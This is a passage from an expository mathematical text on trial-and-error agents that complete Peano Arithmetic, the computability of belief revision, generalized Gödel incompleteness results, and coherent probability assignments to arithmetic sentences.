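| 4 | finds that the last two conflict | 91 is prime | Con(PA) | × |
| 5 | finds that 91 = 7 × 13 | × | – | – |
| 6 | proposes Con(PA) again | × | Con(PA) | – |
| 7 | proposes not-Con(PA) again | × | Con(PA) | not-Con(PA) |
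| 8 | finds the same conflict | × | Con(PA) | × |

From step 1 to step 4, the agent's beliefs contradict PA, but the agent has not yet found the contradiction. At step 5 it withdraws Con(PA), which played no part in the error, and at step 6 it accepts Con(PA) again. After step 8 these positions never change, because PA and Con(PA) are both true and so cannot lead to a contradiction. A longer list would not affect them, since the agent never strikes out a proposal because of a later one.

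If the last two proposals are swapped, so that the list is "91 is prime", not-Con(PA), Con(PA), the agent goes through the same eight steps with the two sentences interchanged. At steps 4 and 8 it strikes out Con(PA), because it now comes second in the conflict. The agent ends up believing that PA is inconsistent.

If the agent accepts not-Con(PA), further deduction will not correct the mistake, because not-Con(PA) is consistent with PA. The procedure removes a sentence only when it finds a refutation, and a failed search for a contradiction in PA, however long, does not refute not-Con(PA).

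### What the agent settles on

Each position settles eventually. We can mark a position 1 if the agent has struck out its proposal, and 0 if it holds a proposal or is empty. In the example, the three positions go from 000 to 001 at step 4, to 100 at step 5 and to 101 at step 8. Whenever the agent strikes out a proposal, one digit changes from 0 to 1 and all the digits to its right return to 0, so the pattern increases as a binary number. The first n positions have 2ⁿ possible patterns, so the agent strikes out a proposal there at most 2ⁿ − 1 times.

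Amidei, Andrews and colleagues (2018) recall in *Trial and Error Mathematics* that a proposal survives in the agent's final beliefs exactly when it is consistent with the axioms and the surviving proposals before it. This is Lindenbaum's rule for accepting a sentence. If the list of proposals contains every sentence of arithmetic, the agent therefore arrives at the completion that Lindenbaum's construction gives for the same order. The agent assumes that a set of sentences is consistent and corrects itself if a contradiction appears, so it never has to determine whether the set is consistent.

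Because the pattern increases, the final belief set is exactly as hard to compute as some computably enumerable set. A program can run the agent and list every finite pattern that the run overtakes, so the set of overtaken patterns is computably enumerable. This set and the final pattern can each be computed from the other.

Scott and Tennenbaum proved that if a completion of PA is exactly as hard as some computably enumerable set, then it is as hard as the halting problem. A dialectical agent that completes PA therefore always reaches a belief set that could be used to solve the halting problem. It cannot reach the low completions, although these are also limit-computable and other trial-and-error procedures can reach them.

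### Replacing a belief instead of dropping it

Mathematicians often repair a conjecture instead of abandoning it. In Andrews and San Mauro's example, the number 2 is a counterexample to "all prime numbers are odd", and the conjecture becomes "all prime numbers greater than 2 are odd". To model this, later systems add a function that gives each sentence a replacement and never leads back to a sentence already tried. A *q-dialectical system* strikes out a proposal after a contradiction and replaces it after a counterexample, while a *p-dialectical system* always replaces it.

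A position may be replaced endlessly, and the positions after it then never settle. No program can tell in general whether a system will do this. The results below are about systems in which every position settles.

Amidei and colleagues compare the systems when deduction follows classical logic. If such a system is consistent and settles everywhere, its final beliefs are complete as well. But the three kinds of system do not reach the same completions of PA:

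| System | Response to trouble | Completions of PA that it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectical | strikes out the proposal | only ones with a computable bound on the number of changes |
| q-dialectical | strikes out or replaces | the same as dialectical systems |
| p-dialectical | always replaces | all of these, and others with no computable bound |

The q-dialectical systems have no advantage here because "there is a counterexample" is itself a sentence in them, and a complete and consistent set of final beliefs contains its negation. Once the agent has permanently accepted the negation, any counterexample to a later proposal is also a contradiction, so the agent discards the proposal. From then on, it behaves like an ordinary dialectical agent.

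A p-dialectical agent gains nothing either if it always replaces a sentence by its negation. To show that other replacements do help, Amidei and colleagues construct a system whose completion differs from a given limit-computable set V. The agent proposes a sentence y and then a sentence x, both independent of everything used so far. The construction adds axioms to PA in response to a program's guesses about V:

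- When the guess is that x belongs to V, it adds the axiom "y and x are not both true". The agent has y in the earlier position, so it gives up x.
- When the guess changes to "x does not belong to V", it adds the axiom "y is false". The agent replaces y with a new independent sentence y′, which does not conflict with x, and x returns.

The next change adds an axiom against y′ and x, and so on. The program's guesses about V settle after finitely many changes, and the agent's final view of x is then the opposite of the correct answer for V. Replacement lets the agent use a single position for any number of rounds. A dialectical agent could not continue this way, because striking out y would use up that position, and only finitely many positions come before x.

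The full construction does this for a whole family of sets at once, if one program can guess membership in all of them. The sets with a computable bound on the number of changes form such a family, so some completion of PA is p-dialectical but not dialectical. The added difficulty is only in the pattern of changes, since the final beliefs of all three systems are still exactly as hard to compute as some computably enumerable set. Every completion of PA that any of them reaches is therefore as hard to compute as the halting problem.

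Amidei and colleagues left open whether, when deduction need not follow classical logic, a q-dialectical system can reach a belief set that no p-dialectical system can. Andrews and San Mauro proved that it can by constructing a q-dialectical system whose final beliefs differ from those of every p-dialectical system.

The construction first puts two proposals, b and c, in opposite orders in the two systems. This is possible because the new system can either strike out an earlier proposal or replace it, while the rival can only replace it. Suppose that b comes first in the rival and c comes first in the new system. The construction then makes b and c contradict each other, so the new system strikes out b. The rival can remove b too only if it derives a counterexample from b and the proposals before it, which do not include c. If that happens, the construction refutes c by itself. In the new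 system b returns, because it conflicted only with c. In the rival, b cannot return unless the rival gives up some other belief that the new system keeps.

This result is compatible with the table because, although every p-dialectical system has an equivalent q-dialectical one, the translation does not always preserve the rules of classical logic. An agent that needs only some workable notion of consequence gains from having both responses, but one that completes PA by classical logic can reach more with replacement alone.

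### Belief revision in a single step

Most research on belief change starts from the *AGM theory*, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson introduced in 1985. An AGM agent's belief set K already contains all its own logical consequences. To accept a new sentence that contradicts K, the agent first gives up enough of K to remove the conflict and then adds the sentence. The first part is *contraction*. The result of removing A from K, written K ÷ A, has to satisfy several postulates, including these:

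- K ÷ A contains all its own consequences and nothing that was not in K.
- If A is not in K, then K ÷ A is the same as K.
- If A is not logically valid, then A is not in K ÷ A.
- Adding A back to K ÷ A restores everything in K.

Usually many sets satisfy the postulates. The agent chooses among them by *entrenchment*, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. Gärdenfors and Makinson tied entrenchment to explanatory power, so that a law ranks above an accidental generalisation even when the evidence for it is no better. A dialectical agent chooses only by the order of its list. As the two runs with Con(PA) show, this order can determine whether a final belief is true.

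AGM theory treats each contraction as a single step and does not describe how the agent computes it. Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, study this for a broad class of logics in which a program can decide whether two sentences are equivalent. They prove that any belief set with infinitely many sentences that are not equivalent to each other has uncountably many contraction functions that no program can compute.

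The proof is a counting argument. It uses an infinite family of beliefs in which any two, joined by "or", make a logically valid sentence. The formulas x ≠ 0, x ≠ 1, x ≠ 2 and so on are an example from arithmetic, because x cannot equal two different numbers. Given an ordering of the family, the agent removes A by removing "A or B", where B is the first member for which this sentence is not valid. Each order gives a different contraction function that satisfies the postulates. There are uncountably many orders but only countably many programs, so most of these functions are uncomputable.

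The argument allows useful exceptions. Klumpp and Ribeiro construct infinitely many computable contraction functions for linear temporal logic, which describes events over an infinite sequence of moments. Engineers use this logic to specify how hardware and software should behave. They represent belief sets by finite automata, for which the necessary questions are decidable.

Their theorem does not cover first-order arithmetic, where no program can decide whether two sentences are equivalent. For arithmetic, a short argument rules out more. Let K be the set of theorems of Q, and let q be the seven axioms of Q joined by "and". Suppose a program could list the members of K ÷ A for any sentence A. We could then find out whether Q proves A by applying the program to "A and q".

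- If Q does not prove A, then "A and q" is not in K. The contraction changes nothing, so q appears on the list.
- If Q proves A, then "A and q" is in K and is not logically valid, so the contraction has to remove it. Since q implies "A and q", the contraction has to remove q too, and q never appears on the list.

So q appears on the list exactly when Q does not prove A. A program could then decide which sentences Q proves by watching the list for q while searching for a proof of A, but no program can decide this. Every contraction function for this belief set is therefore uncomputable in this sense.

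An agent can still approach such a revision by trial and error. Andrews and San Mauro describe how a dialectical system can accept a new sentence b. The agent's old beliefs serve as the proposals, in order of entrenchment, and every deduction may use b as a premise. When a contradiction appears, the agent strikes out an old belief but never b. In the limit, the old beliefs it keeps are consistent with b. The agent can also accept an infinite sequence of new sentences if a program lists them.

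### No signal for the last change

Putnam noted that even when the machine has reached the right answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". If an agent completes PA, no program can compute, for every sentence, a step after which the agent's view of that sentence no longer changes. Such a program would make the final belief set computable, because we could run the agent up to that step and read off its final view, but no completion of PA is computable.

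Knowing the maximum number of changes does not solve the problem. In the run that ends with Con(PA), the pattern after step 8 is 101. Only two larger patterns are possible, 110 and 111, so the agent can strike out at most two more proposals in these positions. To rule out further strikes, it would have to know that PA and Con(PA) are consistent together. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA and Con(PA) together cannot prove that they are consistent.

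The agent can recognise some of its decisions as final. Once it has refuted "91 is prime" from the axioms of PA alone, no later change will permanently restore the sentence, because the refutation does not depend on any other proposal. The same is true of every sentence that PA refutes. Suppose that a program marks some of the agent's beliefs as final and is never wrong. The marked beliefs and the theorems of PA are together consistent, and a program can list their consequences. By Gödel's theorem, these consequences are incomplete. The agent therefore eventually settles on a view about some sentence that the marked beliefs and PA together neither prove nor refute, so the program never marks that view as final.

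An agent that has to act at a particular time must therefore rely on beliefs that may contradict each other and that it may later withdraw. McCarthy and Shapiro defend this kind of procedure in science. A scientist who tries laws in order of complexity may be wrong many times before finding the right one, with no limit known in advance. They consider the method reasonable because it will eventually succeed if some law on the list is correct. A dialectical agent has a similar guarantee that its beliefs will settle and be consistent. But new data will eventually refute a law that makes false predictions, whereas no computation will ever refute the belief that PA is inconsistent.

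## An agent that settles every sentence in the limit, and what it gets wrong

A trial-and-error agent that considers not-Con(PA) before Con(PA) ends up believing that a search for a contradiction in PA will succeed. Considering Con(PA) first prevents this mistake, but no order of sentences prevents every mistake of this kind. Any agent whose beliefs settle on a completion of PA ends up believing that some particular program halts when it actually runs forever. In other words, no limit-computable completion of PA is Σ1-sound.

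### Inseparable sets one level up

The proof repeats the argument that no program decides a completion of PA, but with *oracle programs*, which can look up whether any given ordinary program halts. Let A be the set of oracle programs that output 1 on their own code, and B the set of those that output 0. No oracle program that always halts can separate A from B, for the same reason as with ordinary programs.

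Arithmetic can describe the runs of oracle programs. For each look-up answered "yes", the record of the run can include the complete run of the program that halted, which proves the answer. A "no" can't be proved this way, because no finite record of a run shows that it goes on forever. The statement "t codes a correct run of x" therefore combines a computable test with finitely many claims that particular programs never halt, so it is Π1. Let V(x) be the Σ2 formula "some number codes a correct run of x on its own code that ends with output 1".

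Suppose that C is consistent, contains the theorems of PA and all its own consequences, and contains every true Π1 sentence.

- If n is in A, some number t codes a correct run ending in 1. The claim that it does is a true Π1 sentence, so C contains it, and therefore contains V(n).
- If n is in B, then C contains the claim that some number codes a correct run ending in 0. PA proves by induction that two correct runs of the same program on the same input give the same output. So C contains the negation of V(n) and, being consistent, does not contain V(n).

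C therefore separates A from B. If C were limit-computable, then by the Limit Lemma an oracle program could decide membership in C and so separate A from B, which is impossible. So a limit-computable C must lack some true Π1 sentence. If C is also complete, it contains that sentence's negation, a false Σ1 sentence.

### A false belief about the agent's own future

We can also use the proof to identify one of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent's beliefs settle on a completion C. Let f be an oracle program that finds the agent's final view of V(x), then outputs 0 if the agent accepts it and 1 if the agent rejects it. To find the final view, f uses the method from the Limit Lemma. At each step it uses the oracle to check whether the agent's view will change later, and it stops as soon as the answer is no.

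Let c be the code of f, and let s be the step at which f stops on input c. Every look-up before the last returns "yes" and so has a certificate. The record of the run therefore depends on only one uncertified claim, which is that the agent's view of V(c) never changes after step s.

This claim is true, but C cannot contain it. If it did, C would also contain the result of the run. If the agent finally accepts V(c), then f outputs 0, and C would contain the negation of V(c). If the agent finally rejects V(c), then f outputs 1, and C would contain V(c). Either way C would be inconsistent, so C, being complete, contains the claim's negation. The agent is therefore wrong about V(c) itself, and although it settles its view of V(c) at step s, it ends up believing that this view will change later.

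No observation exposes the mistake. For each particular step after s, PA proves that the agent's view is still the same, so the agent believes this too. Yet it also believes that its view will eventually change. These beliefs are consistent but ω-inconsistent, in Gödel's sense.

Every consistent set of sentences is true in some structure. A structure that fits this agent's beliefs contains the ordinary numbers and extra "numbers" larger than all of them, and the change of view happens at one of the extra ones. Kikuchi and Kurahashi (2017) recall in *Generalizations of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems for Σn-Definable Theories of Arithmetic* that true arithmetic is the only ω-consistent completion of PA. An agent with any other completion therefore believes that some number has a certain property while denying that any particular number has it. In limit-computable completions, unlike some others,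 this already happens with properties that a program can test.

Someone who knew the truth could give the agent the missing Π1 sentence as an axiom and restart it. But its beliefs would then settle on another limit-computable completion, which would contain another false Σ1 sentence.

### Jeroslow's theorem and recurring beliefs

The argument about A and B used the completeness of C only in its last step. Without that step, it proves Jeroslow's 1975 theorem that any consistent, limit-computable set that contains PA and is closed under logical consequence lacks some true Π1 sentence. An incomplete agent may believe neither that sentence nor its negation, as Gödel had shown for an agent that lists the theorems of PA.

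Hájek extended the theorem to higher levels of the hierarchy under extra assumptions. He asked whether a consistent theory could prove every true Π2 sentence if its theorems form a Π3 set. Kikuchi and Kurahashi showed that it cannot. More generally, they proved that if the theorems of a consistent extension of PA form a Πn+1 set, the theory fails to prove some true Πn sentence. For n = 0, this means no consistent extension of PA has a Π1 set of theorems, because PA proves every true Π0 sentence.

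For n = 1, their theorem also covers an agent's recurring beliefs, which are the sentences it accepts at infinitely many steps. These always form a Π2 set. To prove this case, they say that the agent *drops* a sentence at the first step from which it never accepts the sentence again. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D equivalent to "the agent drops D, and does not drop the negation of D at the same step or earlier".

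Suppose the agent's recurring beliefs are consistent, closed under logical consequence, and contain PA and every true Π1 sentence. Because these beliefs are consistent, the agent drops D or its negation.

- If it drops D first, or drops only D, then D is true. This follows from two facts: the agent never accepts D from some step on, and it accepts the negation at that step or later. The first is a true Π1 sentence, and PA can verify the second. The agent's recurring beliefs therefore include D, which contradicts its having dropped D.
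- Otherwise, it drops the negation first, drops both at the same step, or drops only the negation. Then D is false, and this again follows from a true Π1 sentence and a fact that PA can verify. The recurring beliefs therefore include the negation of D, which the agent has dropped.

The proof compares the times at which the agent drops two sentences, much as Rosser's compares the codes of two proofs.

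The theorem does not extend from Π2 sets to Σ2 sets. An agent that assumes "p never halts" for each program p still running has stable beliefs that form a Σ2 set and include every true Π1 sentence. More generally, the consequences of PA and all true Σn+1 sentences form a Σn+1 set that contains every true Πn sentence, so the theorem does not extend to Σn+1 sets at any level n.

### How much soundness incompleteness requires

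Gödel's first theorem also has a version for each level. A theory is *Σn+1-definable* if a Σn+1 formula defines its set of axioms. Kikuchi and Kurahashi proved that every Σn+1-definable, Σn-sound extension of PA leaves some Πn+1 sentence undecided. Salehi and Seraji proved this independently in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* (2016). For n = 0 this is Rosser's theorem, because PA correctly decides every Σ0 sentence by a finite calculation, so an extension of PA is Σ0-sound exactly when it is consistent.

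The proof begins by adding every true Πn sentence to the theory T to form T*. T* is consistent, since otherwise T would refute some true Πn sentence and so prove a false Σn sentence. T* is still Σn+1-definable, and Craig's method, one level up, gives it a Πn set of axioms. Whenever a number codes a proof in T*, T* can therefore prove that it does. This is enough for Rosser's construction to yield a sentence that T* leaves undecided. T also leaves it undecided, because T* proves everything that T proves.

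Blanck (2021), in *Hierarchical Incompleteness Results for Arithmetically Definable Extensions of Fragments of Arithmetic*, compares the role of Q with the true Πn sentences and some induction added to the role of Q alone in ordinary incompleteness proofs. Q proves every true Σ1 sentence, which is enough to verify any proof from axioms that a program can list. For n ≥ 1, the stronger theory proves every true Σn+1 sentence, which is enough to verify any proof from axioms that a Σn+1 formula defines.

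Consistency alone does not guarantee incompleteness when n is at least 1. A limit-computable completion of PA is consistent, complete and Σ2-definable, and Craig's method gives it a Π1 set of axioms. Rosser's argument fails here because it needs the theory to prove correct statements about which proofs are its own. Those statements depend on which sentences are axioms, which may now depend on whether certain programs run forever. If the theory proves false statements about halting, it can also prove false statements about its own axioms.

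Salehi and Seraji found errors of this kind in the literature. One earlier paper claimed that every consistent extension of Q with a Π1 set of axioms leaves some Σ1 sentence undecided. Q together with all true Π1 sentences is a counterexample, since it decides every Σ1 sentence.

The required level of soundness cannot be lowered by even one level. *Gödel's First Incompleteness Theorems for Non-Recursively Enumerable Theories* (Chao 2016) applies Lindenbaum's construction to Q and the true Πn sentences. The resulting theory is complete, Σn+2-definable and Σn-sound. If it were also Σn+1-sound, it would be incomplete.

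Gödel's original assumption, ω-consistency, also comes in degrees. A theory is *n-consistent* if it never proves a Σn sentence "some number has property P" while refuting P for each number. Salehi and Seraji show that a Σn+1-definable, n-consistent extension of Q leaves a Πn+1 sentence undecided. In their proof, either the theory leaves some Πn sentence undecided, or it decides them all correctly and is therefore Σn-sound. The proof does not determine which case holds, and for n ≥ 3, no single program can find an undecided Πn+1 sentence for every such theory from its definition, even with the answers to the n-th halting problem.

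### Believing in one's own soundness

The second incompleteness theorem generalises in the same way. Kikuchi and Kurahashi, and Chao and Seraji (2016) in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σn-definable theories*, showed that no Σn+1-definable, Σn-sound extension of PA proves its own Σn-soundness. The case n = 0 is Gödel's original theorem.

However, an agent that revises its beliefs can reach a belief set that contains a statement of its own consistency. In the simplest case of Chao and Seraji's example, the agent follows Lindenbaum's construction with Con(PA) first on its list. It accepts Con(PA) because PA does not refute it. PA and Con(PA) together prove by induction that no later step introduces a contradiction, so the agent's final belief set C contains the statement that C is consistent.

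Gödel's proof does not apply because the derivability conditions can fail. If a program can list an agent's beliefs, PA can verify that any given belief is on the list. But membership in C is a Σ2 claim, so C can contain a sentence A without containing the claim that it contains A. The agent correctly believes that its beliefs are consistent, but it also believes that a certain program halts when in fact that program runs forever.

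Kikuchi and Kurahashi's proof also shows how such an agent can become convinced of its own soundness. Suppose C contains the false sentence "p halts". We can describe the members of C as "the sentences that are in C, provided that p never halts", which is correct because p never halts. But C contains "p halts", so it also contains the claim that no sentence fits this description. A theory with no axioms proves only logically valid sentences, and for each level of the hierarchy, PA proves that the valid sentences at that level are true. The false sentence therefore lets C prove its own soundness at every level under this description.

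### An agent with a halting oracle

An agent that is given the answer to every halting question can be right about every Σ1 and Π1 sentence. It can also list everything that follows from PA and the true Π1 sentences. This list is sound and includes every true Σ2 sentence, because each one follows from a true Π1 sentence about a particular number.

Even with the oracle, the agent cannot decide which sentences will appear on its list, just as an ordinary program that lists the theorems of PA cannot decide which sentences are theorems. As Godziszewski points out, this follows from Jeroslow's theorem. The list contains every true Π1 sentence, so it is not limit-computable, and a program with a halting oracle can decide only limit-computable sets. The list also omits some true Π2 sentence.

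The agent could instead use the oracle to carry out Lindenbaum's construction on PA and never revise an answer. But the completion is limit-computable, so it contains a false Σ1 sentence. The agent would therefore believe that a certain program halts when it doesn't, even though it could have checked with the oracle.

To avoid this, the agent could accept all the true Π1 sentences before starting the construction. At each later step, it would have to determine whether a new sentence contradicts PA together with these infinitely many truths. A search for a contradiction is an oracle program, and whether it halts is a case of the second halting problem, which the agent's oracle does not solve.

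The agent can still make these decisions by trial and error, as a dialectical agent does, using the looked-up truths as extra axioms. Its beliefs settle on a completion that is right about every Σ1 and Π1 sentence. But this completion has both a Σ3 and a Π3 definition, so by Kikuchi and Kurahashi's theorem for n = 2, it omits some true Π2 sentence and contains that sentence's negation, which is a false Σ2 sentence.

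A false Σ2 belief resembles the earlier mistake about halting. For example, if there are infinitely many twin primes, the agent might believe that there is a last pair. It would still accept, for each particular number, that a larger pair exists.

The same conflict recurs at higher levels when the agent has stronger oracles. In the table, n = 0 means that the agent has no oracle, n = 1 that it can look up which ordinary programs halt, and n = 2 that it can look up the answers to the second halting problem.

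| n | An agent that only lists truths | An agent that completes PA by revising its answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | can list every true Σ1 sentence, but misses a true Π1 sentence | can be consistent, but accepts a false Σ1 sentence |
| 1 | can list every true Σ2 sentence, but misses a true Π2 sentence | can be right about all Σ1 and Π1 sentences, but accepts a false Σ2 sentence |
| 2 | can list every true Σ3 sentence, but misses a true Π3 sentence | can be right about all Σ2 and Π2 sentences, but accepts a false Σ3 sentence |

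## An agent whose probabilities respect every theorem

An agent that completes PA must accept or reject every sentence, including Con(PA) and infinitely many others that PA leaves open. An agent could instead give each sentence a probability and stay unsure about the open ones. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) mentions that a reasoner may do this because it is not certain of the axioms or because the axioms do not settle the question.

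For an agent that accepts PA, a probability function P is *coherent* if it meets two conditions:

- P(A) = 1 whenever PA proves A.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever PA proves that A and B are not both true.

The usual rules of probability follow. "A or not A" is a theorem and its two halves are incompatible, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Sentences that PA proves equivalent have the same probability. If PA proves that A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B). A completion of PA is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

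Mercier and colleagues ask whether such probabilities can meet two demands that Putnam made on inductive logic, the theory of how far evidence supports a hypothesis. The first is that the language be rich enough to express the hypotheses of empirical science. Mercier and colleagues take this to require at least the language of arithmetic. The second is that the probabilities be accessible enough for a machine to use. Ideally, P would be computable, which means that a program can take any sentence and any n and output a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of the sentence's probability.

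### Gaifman's condition

Coherence alone does not tie the probability of "every number has this property" closely to the probabilities of the individual cases. Haim Gaifman proposed a condition in 1964 that does. For every formula ψ(x):

P(some x satisfies ψ(x)) = the limit of P(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or ... or ψ(n)) as n grows.

Equivalently, the probability of "every x satisfies ψ(x)" is the limit of the probability that 0, 1, ..., n all satisfy it.

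Gaifman's condition lets evidence confirm a general law. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to the law that a coin always lands heads, and otherwise thinks the coin is fair. Its probability that the first n tosses are all heads is 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which falls towards 1/2, the probability of the law, so the condition holds for the law. After ten heads, the probability of the law is 1/2 divided by 1/2 + 1/2048, or about 0.999, and it approaches 1 as the heads continue. Another agent violates the condition by giving the law probability 0.3 while its probability for n heads in a row falls only to 0.6. As this agent sees more heads, its probability for the law never exceeds 0.3/0.6 = 1/2.

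The condition also follows from a natural assumption about what the sentences describe. If "all swans are white" means that the first swan is white, the second is white and so on, then the general claim can be false only if one of those swans is not white. Mercier and colleagues prove that an agent satisfies Gaifman's condition if it considers only structures in which every object has a name in the language and adds up probabilities over these structures in the usual way.

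### Why the condition forces the truth

In arithmetic, Gaifman's condition forces an agent to give every sentence probability 0 or 1. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, PA proves each case by a finite calculation. Any finite number of cases together then have probability 1, so the condition gives the conjecture probability 1. If the conjecture is false, PA refutes it with a counterexample, so its probability is 0.

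The same reasoning extends through the arithmetical hierarchy. PA correctly decides every sentence whose quantifiers are all bounded, so these sentences have probability 1 if true and 0 if false. Suppose this also holds for every Πn sentence, and consider a Σn+1 sentence "some k satisfies ψ(k)", where each ψ(k) is Πn.

- If the sentence is true, then ψ(k) is true for some k and has probability 1. The sentence follows from ψ(k), so it also has probability 1.
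- If the sentence is false, every ψ(k) is false and has probability 0. Any finite number of them joined by "or" also have probability 0, and by Gaifman's condition so does the sentence.

A Πn+1 sentence is equivalent to the negation of a Σn+1 sentence, so P also gives it the right probability. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to a Σn or Πn sentence for some n, so P gives probability 1 to exactly the true sentences. Mercier and colleagues prove this, although their printed theorem mistakenly multiplies the probabilities of incompatible sentences instead of adding them. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such a P.

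Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, accepted this result and looked for accessible probabilities elsewhere. Their language adds empirical predicates to arithmetic, such as "toss n lands heads". Their possible worlds all contain the ordinary numbers and differ only in empirical facts, so arithmetical truths have probability 1 from the start. They measure the complexity of P by its values on simple empirical sentences, such as "toss 3 lands heads and toss 7 lands tails", because these values determine all the others. If the tosses are independent and each has a computable chance p of heads, the sentence about tosses 3 and 7 has probability p(1 − p), and P counts as computable.

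Gaifman and Snir use this framework to study how an agent learns from observation. They call an agent dogmatic about a consistent sentence if it gives the sentence probability 0, because no evidence can then raise that probability. For example, an agent certain that a coin is fair will not believe that the coin always lands heads, even after a million heads. Gaifman and Snir prove that an agent with a definable P can always become less dogmatic by adopting a more complex P. They also show that if two agents are dogmatic about the same sentences, each considers it almost certain that they will come to agree as evidence accumulates.

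Mercier and colleagues object that these definable probabilities express uncertainty only about non-arithmetical matters. The agent's full probability function still contains true arithmetic, which no program or formula can specify. As a compromise, the probabilities could cover only arithmetical sentences up to a fixed level, where arithmetic can define truth. But computable probabilities would then cover only sentences whose quantifiers are all bounded, which Mercier and colleagues consider too drastic a restriction.

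### A lottery over completions

An agent can drop Gaifman's condition and stay coherent, but it must then give some probability to structures that contain more than the ordinary numbers. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to not-Con(PA), the claim that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. For every n, PA proves that none of 0, 1, ..., n codes such a proof, so the agent gives probability 0 to the claim that one of them does.

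A coherent P is equivalent to a probability distribution over completions of PA. We can draw a completion from P by going through all the sentences in order, accepting each one with its conditional probability given the earlier choices and otherwise accepting its negation. The result is consistent with PA because any sentence refuted by PA and the earlier choices has conditional probability 0. The probability that the drawn completion contains A is P(A). Conversely, any probability distribution over completions gives a coherent P, where P(A) is the total probability of the completions that contain A.

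If P were computable, a program that flips coins could therefore complete PA, but Jockusch and Soare proved that any such program succeeds with probability 0. There is also a more direct proof, without coin flips, that no coherent P is computable.

### Following the positive probabilities

Suppose a program computes a coherent P. Let A₀, A₁, A₂, ... be all the sentences of arithmetic, and let S be the conjunction of the sentences accepted so far. At the start S is a theorem, with probability 1. For each Aₙ, the program does the following:

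1. It estimates P(S and Aₙ) and P(S and not Aₙ) with smaller and smaller margins of error.
2. It stops when one of the estimates is larger than its margin of error, which shows that the true probability is positive.
3. It accepts Aₙ or its negation accordingly.

The two probabilities in step 1 add up to P(S), which is positive, so at least one of them is positive and the program eventually stops. It never has to confirm that a probability is exactly 0, which no finite series of estimates could do.

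Every conjunction of accepted sentences has positive probability. A sentence that PA refutes has probability 0, so PA refutes no such conjunction, and the accepted sentences are consistent with PA. They include every theorem, because the negation of a theorem has probability 0. The program has therefore computed a completion of PA, which is impossible. This is the main negative result of Mercier and colleagues.

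No program can compute even rough estimates of the agent's probabilities. A program that estimated each probability to within 0.4 would give every theorem at least 0.6 and every refutable sentence at most 0.4, so it would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program can do this, even if any answer is allowed for sentences that are neither.

Computing rising lower bounds that approach the true probabilities is no easier than computing the probabilities themselves. Suppose a program produced such bounds for every sentence, so that an agent could say, for example, "the probability of A is 0.7 or more". Since P(A) = 1 − P(not A), a lower bound on P(not A) gives an upper bound on P(A). These upper bounds would also approach the true probabilities, so the agent could compute P from the two sets of bounds.

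No program can be coherent over PA. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Lopez-Wild argues that such coherence therefore cannot be a norm for real agents, because a rule of rationality should at least be possible to follow. Lopez-Wild ignores limits of time and memory and asks only whether some program could comply. The philosopher Jennifer Carr, whom Lopez-Wild answers, defends ideal norms that people cannot satisfy, because she thinks it is a matter of convention which limitations excuse an agent. The theorem doesn't refute Carr's position, but her position makes every possible computer program irrational about arithmetic, and the norm itself doesn't determine which programs are worse than others.

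### A coherent probability in the limit

Coherent probabilities exist among the limit-computable functions, one level above the computable ones. For each sentence, a program produces a sequence of estimates that converges to the sentence's probability. Any limit-computable completion is an example that uses only the values 0 and 1. A mixture of such completions assigns probabilities between 0 and 1 to the sentences on which they disagree.

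Let T be PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom. Let C₁ be the completion that Lindenbaum's construction produces when Con(PA) and Con(T) come first on the list, and C₀ the completion it produces when not-Con(PA) comes first. The agent gives each completion weight 1/2, so P(A) is 1 if both contain A, 1/2 if one does and 0 if neither does. The last column of the table shows the probability of A after the agent learns Con(PA), which is P(A and Con(PA)) divided by P(Con(PA)).

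| Sentence | In C₁ | In C₀ | Probability | Probability given Con(PA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Con(PA) | yes | no | 1/2 | 1 |
| not-Con(PA) | no | yes | 1/2 | 0 |
| Con(T) | yes | no | 1/2 | 1 |
| if Con(PA), then Con(T) | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |

C₀ rejects Con(T) because PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, so is T. The weights could also be 0.9 and 0.1, which would make the agent fairly confident of Con(PA). An agent without an oracle runs both constructions by trial and error and averages their current guesses. For each sentence, both guesses eventually stop changing, so their average does too.

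This agent has little to learn. It is already certain that Con(PA) implies Con(T), although PA does not prove this, and once it learns Con(PA), every probability becomes 0 or 1. Mixing more completions leaves the agent more to learn. Let Cₖ now be the completion that results from moving the sentence Aₖ to the front of the list, and give C₀, C₁, C₂, ... the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A program with a halting oracle can compute this mixture to any precision by working through enough of the completions, so the mixture is still limit-computable. Every sentence that PA does not refute now has positive probability, because some completion starts from it. After the agent learns a sentence B that PA does not refute, every sentence A consistent with B and PA still has positive probability, because "A and B" is also on the list. The agent is therefore never dogmatic in Gaifman and Snir's sense,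 and there are always sentences it is uncertain about.

Mercier and colleagues, who build a finite mixture from completions with different empirical starting points, conclude that, for finite beings, a probability computable only in the limit is as useless as one that no formula can define. They point out that statisticians also rely on results about the limit of ever larger samples, but that those results often come with a rate of convergence. No computable rate can exist here, because a program that could find, for every sentence, a step after which the estimate stays within 0.4 of its limit could also produce the rough estimates that no program can produce.

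Under any coherent P, definable or not, an agent that finds a proof of A knows that P(A) is 1. But only a limit-computable P has a program whose estimates converge to the probability of every sentence, including those that PA leaves open. For the open sentences, though, the agent has no general way to tell how much its current estimate may still change.

### Demski's prior

The mixture depends on an arbitrary list of sentences. Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) instead generates sentences at random from a grammar that picks each piece of syntax with a fixed probability, so shorter sentences tend to be more likely. When generating a subscript, for example, the process could choose each of the ten digits with probability 1/11 and stop with probability 1/11, which would give the subscript in f₄₀ a probability of 1/1331.

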